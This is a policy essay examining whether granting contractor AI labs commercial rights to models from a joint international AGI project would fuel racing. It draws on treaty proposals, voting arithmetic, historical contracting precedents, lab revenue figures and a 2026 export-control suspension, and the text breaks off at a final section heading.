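# Would letting contractor AI labs sell models from a joint public project keep the AI race going?

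## What would a contractor lab be allowed to sell?

In a joint project, several governments would together fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. No such project exists yet, and private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the frontier models. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) knew of no government or international body with its own effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do almost any economically useful work a person can do.

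Two proposals for a joint project are detailed enough to argue with. One is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill that ends with a draft treaty. MacAskill expects to be wrong about the specifics and offers them to give people something to criticize. The other, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies.

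Both authors would have the project work through private labs. A contractor lab does development work for the project under contract but stays privately owned, so someone has to decide what it may do with the results. A commercialization right would let the lab sell a project-derived model, or products built on one, for its own profit. "Project-derived" covers any model that the project trains and any model that a lab later builds from the project's weights, methods, data or outputs.

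Governments would hire labs mainly because the labs and their suppliers have what the project needs. Belfield writes that a large training run needs chips, talent, data and energy, and that a few large companies hold almost all of them. To take over those companies, the US government would have to pay the market price, which he puts in the trillions of dollars, or expropriate them against strong legal and political opposition. It has also had little practice with large nationalizations in recent decades. MacAskill's project would contract one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

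A main aim of both designs is to reduce racing, where developers give up caution for speed because they fear a rival will get there first. Forethought ranks at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development second among a project's goals, after political feasibility. The monopolist could slow down at dangerous moments, and MacAskill thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. Belfield argues that market competition, shareholders and finite cash push companies to build and release quickly, and that companies do not bear all the harm from an accident. An allied project with a clear lead would face less of that pressure. But he ranks such a project as the least feasible of his three options, behind a private and a national one, and MacAskill worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. There is no working project to check these arguments against.

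### Who would be racing whom

The word "racing" covers three contests, and a right to sell could affect each of them differently.

Contractor labs might race one another. If the project hires two, they compete for staff and the next contract, and also for customers if they are allowed to sell models. The important factor is the contested prize, the part of the profit that a lab gets only if it is ahead of its rivals. Bostrom describes this mechanism in a world with several AGI companies, where one firm holds back a product it thinks is harmful and another supplies it instead and takes the profit. A project with only one contractor would not have this competition within it.

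The project may also race private labs that stay outside it. MacAskill addresses this with an outside-training ban, under which nobody in the member countries may train frontier models except within the project or with its approval. His draft sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) and lets the project change it. Without a ban, outside labs would keep training and the project would have to stay ahead of them.

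Rival states could also keep the race going. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse that. Either way, a rival government may stay out and build its own systems, and it will judge the project by how far ahead the project appears to be, however little the labs inside compete with each other.

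A sale can have opposite effects on the race between states and the race between contractors. Revenue from a commercial product might fund a longer lead over a rival state while also giving two contractors a reason to rush to beat each other. Anyone who says that commercial rights keep "the race" going therefore has to specify who is racing.

### What a lab could carry away

The most valuable thing a lab could take from the project is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the project's help. Weights are also the easiest thing to guard, because they are stored in files. Forethought proposes encrypting them, if the technology allows, and giving each founding member a part, so that they can be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders agree.

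Training methods are harder to keep inside the project. A method may be a choice of data mixture, a way of scoring answers, or the knowledge that some expensive idea failed, and an engineer can remember it without copying a file. Staff also gain broader know-how, since people who spend two years on the world's largest training run get better at training runs. If the same people also work on the lab's private models, there is no clear moment of transfer that a contract could forbid.

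Data can leave the project as training datasets or as text that the project's model writes. A lab can use that text for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The lab does not need the other model's weights to do this. It can collect as many outputs as the owner permits through an API, which lets it use the model over a network.

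Last comes reputation. A lab that built the governments' model will tell its customers so, and investors will draw their own conclusions.

Even a contractor with no right to sell anything from the project gains some commercial value, because its staff keep what they learned there. A ban on selling project-derived models formally covers models that use the project's methods, but to enforce this, the members would have to show that a technique came from the project and not from the lab's own research, when the same few hundred people did both. The ban therefore restricts the use of the project's weights more tightly than the use of its staff's knowledge.

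### A ladder of rights

Between no right to sell and outright ownership lie at least two intermediate arrangements.

| Right | What the lab may do | Who holds the weights | Who controls the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee only | Charge the project for its work | The project | The project |
| Resale of API access | Sell use of the project's model to its own customers | The project | The project sets the safeguards; the lab sets its price |
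| Licence to fine-tune and sell | Train the model further and sell the altered version | The lab, unless it tunes on the project's machines | The lab, within the licence |
| Full ownership | Sell, alter and build successors as the law allows | The lab | The lab |

Under a fee-only contract, the lab's income depends on its work and the terms it negotiated. It may still hurry to win the next contract, but it has no product to get to market before a competitor. A lab that resells API access is something like a distributor. It earns a margin on each customer, and the project can change the model or cut off access if something goes wrong.

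A licence to fine-tune (to train a finished model further on a smaller body of material) gives the lab a product of its own. Two contractors with the same base model could then compete to adapt it better and sooner. The project can keep the weights on its own machines if the tuning is done there. If the lab tunes the model on its own machines instead, the project has to hand over a copy and rely on the contract to limit how the lab uses it.

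Of these arrangements, Bostrom's proposal gives companies the most commercial freedom, and it involves no joint project. Private AGI companies own the models and decide what to develop, whom to sell to, at what price and under what conditions of use. Investors all over the world may buy shares. The host government can block a dangerous product, but Bostrom would have it promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively. He wants the law to make expropriation as difficult and costly as possible. Those promises would be a drawback for a joint project whose members wanted to be able to change their minds. The members could end a resale contract, but they could not recall weights that a company owned and had copied to its own data centres.

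The members could attach limits at any of the three upper rungs. The main candidates are a delayed release (a required wait between the project's first use of a model and its sale), a capability cap (a ceiling on what the commercial version can or will do) and a field-of-use restriction (a licence term that allows use or sale for some purposes only).

### Who could grant the right under MacAskill's treaty

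Under MacAskill's draft, a contractor lab could not sell the project's models by default. The project, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite organization, owns the intellectual property in its work, including the models. Transferring that property to a private company, and with it the ability to commercialize, is a "major decision" that needs two thirds of the votes.

The draft allocates votes by equity, the members' ownership shares in the project. The United States holds 52%, and the eight other founders (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) together hold 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. The remaining 23% is left for later members to buy.

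If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52% of the votes and cannot grant the right alone, because that requires 66.7%. Its eight allies hold another 15%, so the nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. The allies average just under 1.9 points each, so one typical ally voting no would block the proposal unless countries outside the founding group supplied the missing votes. The allies can never grant the right if the United States objects.

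Companies may buy into the 23%, but company-held shares earn profits without carrying votes. Each share a company buys therefore removes one vote from the total and raises each voting shareholder's percentage of the vote.

| Who buys the 23% | Votes in total | US share of votes | All founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 75.7% |
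| Companies only | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |

In the last row the United States passes two thirds without any ally. It reaches two thirds once companies hold 22 of the 23 points, because that leaves 78 points voting and 52 is two thirds of 78. Two features of the draft make this threshold easier to reach than it sounds. First, the members sell the 23% in stages, so if unsold shares do not vote, the project starts in the last row. Second, it is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing votes at all, because the draft lists profits but not influence among those countries' benefits. If that 10% does not vote either, the threshold drops to 12 points. The treaty invites companies worth more than a trillion dollars to become members, so the parent company of a contractor lab could be one of the nonvoting shareholders that make two thirds easier to reach.

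The main text of Forethought's note says that major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which is six of the nine, but the treaty text in the appendix mentions only the share of votes. If the founders' agreement is required, the United States always needs the support of five other founders. Otherwise, it could hand the models to an American company on its own authority if enough of the other shareholders were companies without votes. Encryption of the weights is a partial safeguard, because decrypting them also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, and a company would gain little from owning a model it cannot decrypt.

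The draft is less clear about more limited forms of sale, such as reselling API access. Its wording ties commercialization to a transfer of intellectual property, and a lab that only resells API access receives none. When to deploy a model is a separate major decision. Once the members have made it, though, choosing a contractor to sell the model looks like ordinary business, which needs only a simple majority, and the United States has that by itself. Allies who wanted a say over every form of sale would have to write that into the treaty.

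### What contractors have usually been allowed to keep

The historical Intelsat had a different rule on inventions. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites, and it had outside companies develop the technology under competitive contracts (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). Under Article 17 of the permanent Operating Agreement, which took effect in 1973, contractors kept ownership of the inventions and technical information they generated (copy published by the Government of Malta). Intelsat was to acquire only the rights it needed, and in contract work those rights were non-exclusive.

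In return, Intelsat could see everything a contractor invented on the job without paying. It and its members could use those inventions free of charge for the Intelsat system, and for any other purpose on "fair and reasonable terms" agreed with the owner. The governing board could depart from contractor ownership only if keeping to it would harm Intelsat, Intelsat needed patent protection in some country, and the contractor would not or could not get that protection in time.

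Intelsat did own its satellites, but the comparison with AI is awkward here. A satellite and the invention behind it are separate property, so Intelsat could keep the satellite and leave the invention to the manufacturer, who still had to build another satellite to serve another customer. Model weights are the working asset and also hold much of what the research produced, and a copy costs almost nothing. A rule that leaves "inventions" to the contractor would need to specify whether the weights count as inventions. MacAskill's draft gives the project both the weights and the inventions, so it hardly follows its namesake, Intelsat, on this point.

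Belfield's proposal is closer in spirit to the old Intelsat. He would model the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the US government and its allies share the costs while Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors do the work. He expects the companies to profit from frontier AI, because he thinks they wouldn't participate willingly otherwise. Any arrangement on the ladder could provide that profit, including a generous fee, so his view does not by itself imply ownership. Allies would not have the blocking power that MacAskill gives them. Belfield thinks it more likely that Washington would make the decisions and consult the allies, who could complain or leave.

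US contracting practice also favours the contractor. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets small firms, universities and other non-profits keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, and presidential policy has treated larger firms similarly since 1983. The government gets a free licence for its own purposes. For software, the Defense Department's standard terms leave ownership with the contractor and give the government a licence whose breadth depends on who paid for development. If public money covered all the development, officials may use the software, alter it and pass it to anyone, including the contractor's competitors. A lab under those terms could sell what it built, but it might not be the only seller. It is debatable whether model weights count as software, technical data or something else under these rules.

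A treaty that barred contractors from selling models would therefore break with what American firms expect. This is more relevant to bargaining than to safety, because the drafters of those rules had in mind patents and ordinary software, not a general-purpose system that might speed up research on its own successor.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government has already begun one large AI programme with frontier labs among its partners. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, published in the Federal Register, directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal data and work with companies and universities. This is a national programme rather than a joint one. Its stated purpose is to help win a global race in AI, whereas MacAskill and Belfield want a lead partly so that developers can slow down.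 But the government still had to address the same question of who may sell the results.

The order requires the Energy Secretary to set "clear policies" on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization of the intellectual property that the Mission produces, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments, but it sets no terms itself. Partnerships must protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit", requirements that almost any rule on what labs may sell would meet. The order gives the Secretary deadlines of 60 to 270 days for several other tasks but none for this one.

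The first agreements that followed were preliminary. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories of memorandums. Some signatories had active projects with the department or its laboratories, while others had only expressed interest. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as one to "explore opportunities" for further work together, which is a much weaker commitment than a licence. The order also requires a yearly report to the President on the Mission's partnerships and any resulting commercialization. The first report is due by 24 November 2026, but the order does not require its publication.

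## Could a project recruit labs, staff and money without commercial rights?

A joint project that gives its contractors nothing to sell must recruit them some other way. Belfield doubts that this would work well in the United States, and he argues in detail for letting labs profit. He starts with the ways a government could deal with unwilling companies: it could buy them, seize them or order them to work.

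Buying them has become more expensive since he wrote. His 2024 estimate of trillions of dollars was made with the large technology companies in mind. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares. Those two labs would together come to $2.65 trillion. Google DeepMind would add to the cost, and a buyer would have to get it from Alphabet.

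Seizing the companies would bring lawsuits, which Belfield thinks could be lengthy, and the project could lose its lead while the courts decided. The main legal tool for compelling the companies to work would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. Belfield points out that it mostly lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. That might secure chips or time in a data centre, but a research programme also depends on people volunteering their best ideas. He therefore favours a partnership in which the companies can profit.

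Staff also have a financial interest in commercial rights, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity. Executives' wealth therefore depends on the company making money from frontier AI, and a researcher with a large shareholding would lose money if investors decided that the best models would never reach the market. Belfield extends this argument to the whole stock market. Technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, and he thinks no US government would want to cause a crash by cutting them off from AI profits.

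How much a lab gives up under a no-sales rule depends on what else it may sell. If contractors can go on training their own frontier models, the rule only denies them an extra product. If training outside the project is banned, they also cannot replace their existing models as those age. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Forethought's draft treaty combines the ban with a default against commercialization, so labs would give up a great deal. Belfield proposes a gentler route to a similar monopoly, in which chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, or only to the project. Private developers could still train smaller models or build on the project's.

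### What AI firms told Bowne

Belfield is predicting how companies would behave. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis on why AI firms do or don't work with the US Defense Department, gives some evidence of what they say they want. Bowne invited 370 firms in the United States whose products a military might use, and 111 completed his survey. He then interviewed 15 of the respondents, chosen for their variety, to learn the reasons for their answers.

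Of the firms that answered the question, 57.27% called the ability to negotiate intellectual property rights "extremely important", 25.45% "very important" and 13.64% "somewhat important". The other four firms (3.64%) did not find it even somewhat important. Intellectual property came up more than any other topic in the interviews, and several interviewees described the decision to grant rights over it as existential for their company.

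Firms that want to negotiate may still be willing to work without a deal, but Bowne also asked what would stop a firm from working with the Department. Of the 100 firms that answered, 55 picked a demand for "unlimited rights", the Department's broadest licence, which lets it pass the technology to anyone. Only 28 picked "government purpose rights", which let outsiders who receive the technology use it only on the government's behalf. The gap suggests that many firms would accept the government having their code as long as competitors can't sell it.

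Neither question quite describes a no-sales rule. A contractor that grants unlimited rights may still sell its product. The firms in Bowne's study feared losing control of things they already owned. A joint project could protect those things, for example by promising never to show one contractor's earlier methods to another, while keeping its own models off the market. Price also mattered. One interviewee said the question of rights "depends a lot on the money", and most accepted that the government might need broader rights if it paid fairly and kept the technology from third parties.

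Other answers weaken the case for commercial rights. Asked why they would work with the Department, 71% of firms chose contributing to national security and 71% chose challenging projects. Fewer chose profitability (57%), favourable intellectual property terms (25%) or access to secondary markets (24%). Firms cited the length (68%) and complexity (60%) of the process as reasons for staying away far more often than intellectual property concerns (35%). Some may have chosen national security out of politeness, since Bowne worked for the Department and told participants so.

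The survey supports the modest claim that AI firms care a lot about who controls their technology, and that a project that took a hard line on this would lose some of them. Its percentages are not a forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample was not random, about 84% of the firms counted as small businesses for a defence contract, and nearly half were early-stage start-ups. A start-up with one product has more to fear from a leak than a frontier lab does, and much less power to bargain over the contract. Bowne was also describing his interviews in print by February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

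Some recruitment problems would remain even with generous commercial rights. One start-up told Bowne that it lost 12 job candidates when they heard about its defence contract, because they thought any defence work unethical. Belfield expects strict security to hurt recruitment and retention too. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms, and some foreign nationals could not work there. Forethought suggests that an international project would recruit more easily than a national one, since some of the best researchers might be reluctant to work for a single government.

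### How much money would the project have to replace?

The labs' sales give a first idea of how much a project might have to pay them to give up commercial rights. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes that figure from a filing with the US securities regulator. For OpenAI, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) gives $50 billion, correcting the figure of nearly $70 billion that Mills's *Scoop* (2026) had attributed to unnamed sources nine days earlier. At these rates, the two labs together would sell about $131 billion a year.

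| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, October 2026 | $50bn | $81bn | $131bn |
| Third-quarter revenue | $10bn | $17bn | $27bn |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $10.9bn | $0.6bn | $11.5bn |
| Third-quarter operating costs (revenue plus loss) | $20.9bn | $17.6bn | $38.5bn |
| Valuation sought | $1,250bn | $1,400bn | $2,650bn |

The sum is rough because a run rate is not audited annual income and the two October figures have different dates. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from an anonymous source, and The Straits Times notes that the companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Multiplying the third-quarter total by four gives only $108 billion, because sales were growing so fast. That growth may not continue, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that Anthropic's own filing includes a warning that growth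 may slow sharply.

Revenue also understates the cost of running the labs. Adding the operating losses reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the two labs' spending at around $38.5 billion in three months, or $154 billion a year at that pace. A project that took both labs off the market would have to replace their investors' money as well as their customers'. But some of the $154 billion pays for running models for those customers, and a project that sold nothing would avoid most of that expense.

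Labs' existing spending commitments are also an obstacle. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, which is more than its current sales. A lab with those obligations could not stop selling models and live on a modest fee, so the project would have to take over some of the contracts. That may be less of a burden than it sounds, since the project would need many data centres anyway.

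Even these sums look small next to the training runs MacAskill has in mind. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so runs three or ten times larger would cost $3 trillion or $10 trillion. A full year of both labs' sales, at $131 billion, would cover about 4% of the smaller figure and 1.3% of the larger. Governments that could raise $3 trillion could probably also afford to do without sales. However, MacAskill thinks putting even $1 trillion into one project might be politically quite difficult.

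Belfield's cost estimates are lower. He expects a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and its computing cluster to cost around ten times as much. At the bottom of that range, a year's sales would pay for both the run and the cluster. The lost revenue would therefore matter more for a more modest project.

The revenue would go to the labs, so it would help the project only if a lab charged less for its work in return or the members took a share. A commercialization right is therefore a way to pay a contractor without using the public budget, which is a large part of its political appeal. Belfield notes that governments borrowed heavily for the world wars, and to a lesser extent for the financial crisis and Covid-19, but would not borrow trillions for clean energy and instead used limited public funds to attract private money. He expects them to treat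 AI more like clean energy than like a war. If he is right, a project that excluded private investors would struggle to raise money. A serious AI accident or a sudden advance by a rival state might make governments more willing to borrow.

### Two contractors at Hanford

In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb programme, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and operate plants for making plutonium. The main site was at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it left the patent rights to the government. It also wanted to leave the business soon after the war.

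DuPont had good reasons to accept such an odd contract. In the 1930s, Senate hearings on the arms trade examined its profits from the First World War, and critics called it a merchant of death. A large fee for work on a secret weapon would have revived the charge. Plutonium also had little to do with its main business, chemicals, so it gave up few sales by renouncing the patents. The government took on the financial risk of accidents, and the war made the request hard to refuse.

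DuPont left Hanford after the war, and General Electric took over in September 1946. As part of the bargain, the government agreed to pay for an atomic power laboratory near the company's works in Schenectady, New York. General Electric made turbines and generators for power stations, so if reactors were going to replace coal furnaces, it needed to understand them before its competitors did.

The laboratory gave General Electric knowledge but no right to sell reactors. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed a month before the company took over Hanford, kept fissile material and the plants that produced it under government control. Congress did not allow private ownership of reactors until 1954, and General Electric later sold them. So in 1946 the company accepted the prospect of a market that the law did not yet allow.

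OpenAI and Anthropic are more like General Electric than DuPont, and they have more at stake than either. General Electric could have kept selling turbines and light bulbs if atomic power had failed, but the two labs' main business is what the project would build. Their staff also have more at stake than DuPont's did. A chemical engineer at Hanford could return to a career in chemicals after the war and held no shares whose value depended on plutonium.

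DuPont is still a relevant precedent. In 1950 it agreed to build and run another plutonium plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, again for a fee of one dollar. The Korean War had begun and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but this was not a world war, and DuPont stayed until 1989. A joint project might look for a similar contractor among companies that earn most of their money elsewhere, such as a large cloud company to run the data centres. But most people who know how to train frontier models work at companies that want to sell them.

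General Electric's bargain may be easier to copy. Even a lab with a fee-only contract could accept a low fee if it expected to use its new know-how and reputation later. Forethought's draft treaty leaves some room for that because it is only an interim arrangement. The members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. A lab might bet that the later agreement would let it sell frontier models again. Its investors would probably not pay much for that chance, because they could be waiting almost two decades and AGI might have transformed the industry by then.

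### What else could the project offer?

Governments could pay the labs in ways other than commercial rights, though most would require more cash. The simplest is a high fee. The two labs made operating losses in the third quarter, so any fee above cost would improve on their current earnings. But their owners expect future profits, which the $2.65 trillion valuation reflects. If the owners wanted an 8% annual return on that sum, the fee would have to be $212 billion a year. When a US research contract reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee, the law limits the fee to 15% of the estimated cost, which would be $23 billion on annual costs of $154 billion. An international project could set its own rules, but a fee nine times the usual maximum would draw scrutiny from legislators.

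Schneier and Sanders doubt the valuations used in this calculation. They argue that the labs may never be sustainably profitable, because models are costly to train and cheap competitors are only months behind. If investors reject the two companies, Schneier and Sanders want the US government to turn them into public laboratories. Executives and investors would not get large payouts, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. Researchers who objected could move to a private lab, if any still paid more.

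In that scenario, a project would hardly need commercial rights to recruit, because private labs would have little to offer instead. The scenario had not happened by November 2026. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, but Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47% in a quarter, and investors were still valuing both labs in the trillions. A ban on training outside the project could lower the labs' value by itself, and would leave researchers in the member countries with fewer places to work. Investors would then blame the governments for their losses, which could lead to the lawsuits that Belfield wants to avoid.

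The project could also buy out the staff's shares without buying the companies. At current valuations, it would pay $265 billion for every 10% of the two labs that employees own. Some staff would retire if they were paid all at once, so it would be better to spread the payments over several years of service. This would address Belfield's worry about equity pay, but it wouldn't compensate the outside investors, who might still press the labs to refuse the contract.

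Prizes would let governments pay only for results, such as a model that passes a demanding safety test. Labs would still need money while they worked, and a prize for the first to finish would encourage them to race. Governments could avoid this by paying every lab that met the standard, but the total cost would be higher.

A contractor could also profit from the project's success without selling any models by buying shares in the project, as Forethought's draft allows. This would be a form of profit pooling. Governments might instead take shares in the labs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize labs and prefers small public stakes in return for help with computing, energy or contracts. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, which would be worth $62.5 billion at its latest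 valuation. But a government stake in a lab is a poor replacement for commercial rights, because it pays off only if the lab makes money. Kalash also worries that a government with shares in a company would be less willing to investigate it.

The work itself may attract many researchers more than anything else the project could offer. MacAskill hopes that much larger training runs would make companies want to join. Governments could bring those runs forward by ordering chips in advance, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules. With a ban on training outside the project, it would be the only place in the member countries to do frontier research. Bowne's respondents chose challenging projects more often than profit, though their answers may be limited evidence here. I therefore expect that, without commercial rights, a project that paid well would find it easier to recruit capable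 staff than to satisfy the labs' shareholders.

Compulsion would help least with recruiting and keeping staff. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government could give the project priority for chips and data-centre time, but it could not stop a researcher from resigning. The allies could not use the Act and would have to rely on Washington. The Act may be most useful in negotiations, because a lab that knows the government can claim its suppliers' output first has less bargaining power when it asks for the right to sell the project's models.

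## Would sales by contractors spread the benefits to other countries?

A country that can buy good AI has less reason to build or steal its own. Forethought aims to design the project so that other countries benefit enough from it to have little to gain by stealing weights or racing. The labs already sell to customers around the world, so letting them sell models derived from the project looks like a quick way to deliver those benefits.

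To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose a frontier model would be worth $100 billion a year to a country and cost $50 billion a year to build and maintain. Without access to anyone else's model, the country gains $50 billion a year by building its own. If it can buy access worth $90 billion a year after subtracting the price, buying is the better choice.

Buying access is worth less if a foreign government might cut it off. If the probability of a cutoff in a given year is p, buying is worth 90(1 − p) on average, in billions of dollars, and building becomes the better choice once p passes 44%. Few suppliers are that unreliable, but a sudden cutoff could also do damage if banks and hospitals had come to depend on the model. If that damage is $500 billion, the value of buying falls to 90(1 − p) − 500p, and a risk of about 7% is enough to justify building. The more a country relies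 on bought AI, the smaller the risk that would justify building its own, so years of successful sales could make buyers more nervous by increasing their reliance.

The argument is also stronger for economic motives than for military ones. Belfield expects other states to fear that a national project would use its AI against their security and sovereignty, and to respond by racing. Selling them a model would do little to reduce that fear, because a government is unlikely to base its defence on a system that its rival runs.

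### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, customers outside the United States saw how they might lose access to American models. Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public and had given a more limited group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

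The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in hacking. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders check the claim.

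In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the export controls on Mythos and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign users of Mythos had to wait longer. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government had cleared Mythos for US organizations, but Anthropic still had to arrange access for its international partners.

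Anthropic wanted to sell throughout, so a right to sell would not have prevented the suspension. Hiring several American contractors would not have helped much either. Gold notes that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Contractors in different countries would give buyers more protection, as long as no single government could stop them all.

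A joint project could make the problem worse in one respect. In June, customers could still use Anthropic's older models or turn to other companies. If a ban on training outside the project left only one line of frontier models, the same order could leave foreign buyers with no comparable substitute.

### Would allies build their own?

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the suspension, Leicht (2026) argues that unreliable access pushes allies towards a frontier project of their own. If frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies cannot rely on the United States for it, a reasonable country needs its own, whatever the cost. No single ally could afford that, so he sketches a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and expects Washington to tempt members away with data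 centres and exemptions from export controls.

Leicht invites readers to take this either as a plan or as a demonstration that the idea could never work. He still thinks access deals with the United States are the best option, but he argues that the case for building gets stronger as American access gets worse.

Belfield considered a similar possibility in 2024, in which allies shut out of a US project pool their chip industries, researchers and energy. He calls this their second-best choice, and doubts that it is credible because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. The allies could still slow the American project by withholding things it needs. A joint project that sold its models unreliably might therefore lead some of its own suppliers to compete with it.

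European researchers disagreed about what to do after the suspension. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin says Europe needs to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replies that Europe could not compete with Fable 5 and should instead secure access by contract, using data-centre investment and trade threats as leverage. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, supports homegrown labs but wants a bargaining coalition in case they fail. She says Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing power, while the United States has more than 75%.

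Businesses seem less worried than governments. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes analysts who say most European firms still put performance ahead of control over the technology they depend on. A European frontier model would need these firms as customers, though they don't decide whether a state builds one.

In December 2026, seven European countries launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as an effort to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. This seems to fit Leicht's prediction, though the laboratory's resources are modest. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the first phase should mobilize a little over €1 billion, partly in kind, and the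 founding partners include the American chipmaker AMD. The laboratory will study new training methods and models of the physical world, among other things, rather than concentrate on chatbots.

The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 processors around the clock. If these were Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, running at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a year. That is a seventh of the threshold at which MacAskill's ban would begin, and the total would stay below it even with chips three times as fast. The laboratory may eventually reduce Europe's dependence, but its public computing power would not be enough to race for the frontier.

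### Four channels

Sales by contractors are one of at least four ways to share the project's benefits. MacAskill proposes that the project sell API access itself. Countries that stayed in good standing by not training frontier models could buy cheap but restricted access to whichever models the project opened to them. Belfield proposes licensing operators in each country to fine-tune the model and serve it to local customers. MacAskill would also give countries in good standing a share of the profits.

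| Channel | What the other country gets | Who sets the price | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor labs sell | Products from several companies | The labs, in competition | The lab, its home government or the project |
| The project sells API access | Use of the project's model | The project | The project, or a government that controls its data centres |
| Licensed local operators | A model adapted and run inside the country | The operator, within its licence | The local government; the project can withhold later versions |
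| Profit shares | Money | Nobody, as there is no sale | The project |

MacAskill's draft would make API access less dependent on Washington by putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States. It would also give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, mainly to protect against an American takeover. If one leader could use a switch alone, any of the nine governments could cut off foreign customers.

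Local operators would offer the most reliable service if they held the weights, although the project would then have more copies to protect. Belfield compares this channel with uranium enrichment, where a few plants enrich uranium and many countries buy the fuel to run their own reactors. But a reactor eventually needs more fuel, while an operator can run the same weights for years. If a supplier stopped deliveries, the country would still have a useful, though ageing, model.

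The nuclear comparison also shows that a broken supply arrangement can encourage a country to build its own capacity. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and expected a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran never received the fuel, and its officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Iran's government had other reasons too, since it wanted the option of a bomb, but the episode made its official reason easier to defend.

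### What a profit share would pay

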